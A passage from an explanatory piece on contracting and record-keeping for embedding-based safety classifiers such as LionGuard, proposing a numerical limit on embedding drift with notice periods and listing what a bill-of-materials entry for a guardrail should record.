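A contract clause on changes needs a numerical limit, because embeddings vary slightly even when the model stays the same. The vendor could publish the embeddings of 1,000 reference texts and promise 90 days' notice before any change that would lower a text's cosine similarity to its published embedding below 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.8°. The variation that one forum user measured between repeated calls is well within this limit, but the change that another reported for Dutch sentences would have required notice. The notice would let customers know when to test their thresholds, though the limit can't guarantee that a threshold still works.

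Deployers can keep the other records without the vendor's consent. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, both have fields for machine-learning models. An entry for a guardrail should include:

- the encoder's name, maker and hosting platform, with its version number or file revision
- the request settings, such as vector length, task instruction and maximum text length
- the head's version, its maker, and who holds the training data
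- the threshold, the date someone set it, and the false-positive rate measured that day
- the stored embeddings of a few reference texts

GovTech's sample code names the encoder for each version of LionGuard and gives the vector length for version 2. It omits the encoder's version and reference embeddings, which a developer would need to prove that the encoder had changed. These could also matter in court, because under the new directive judges can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.
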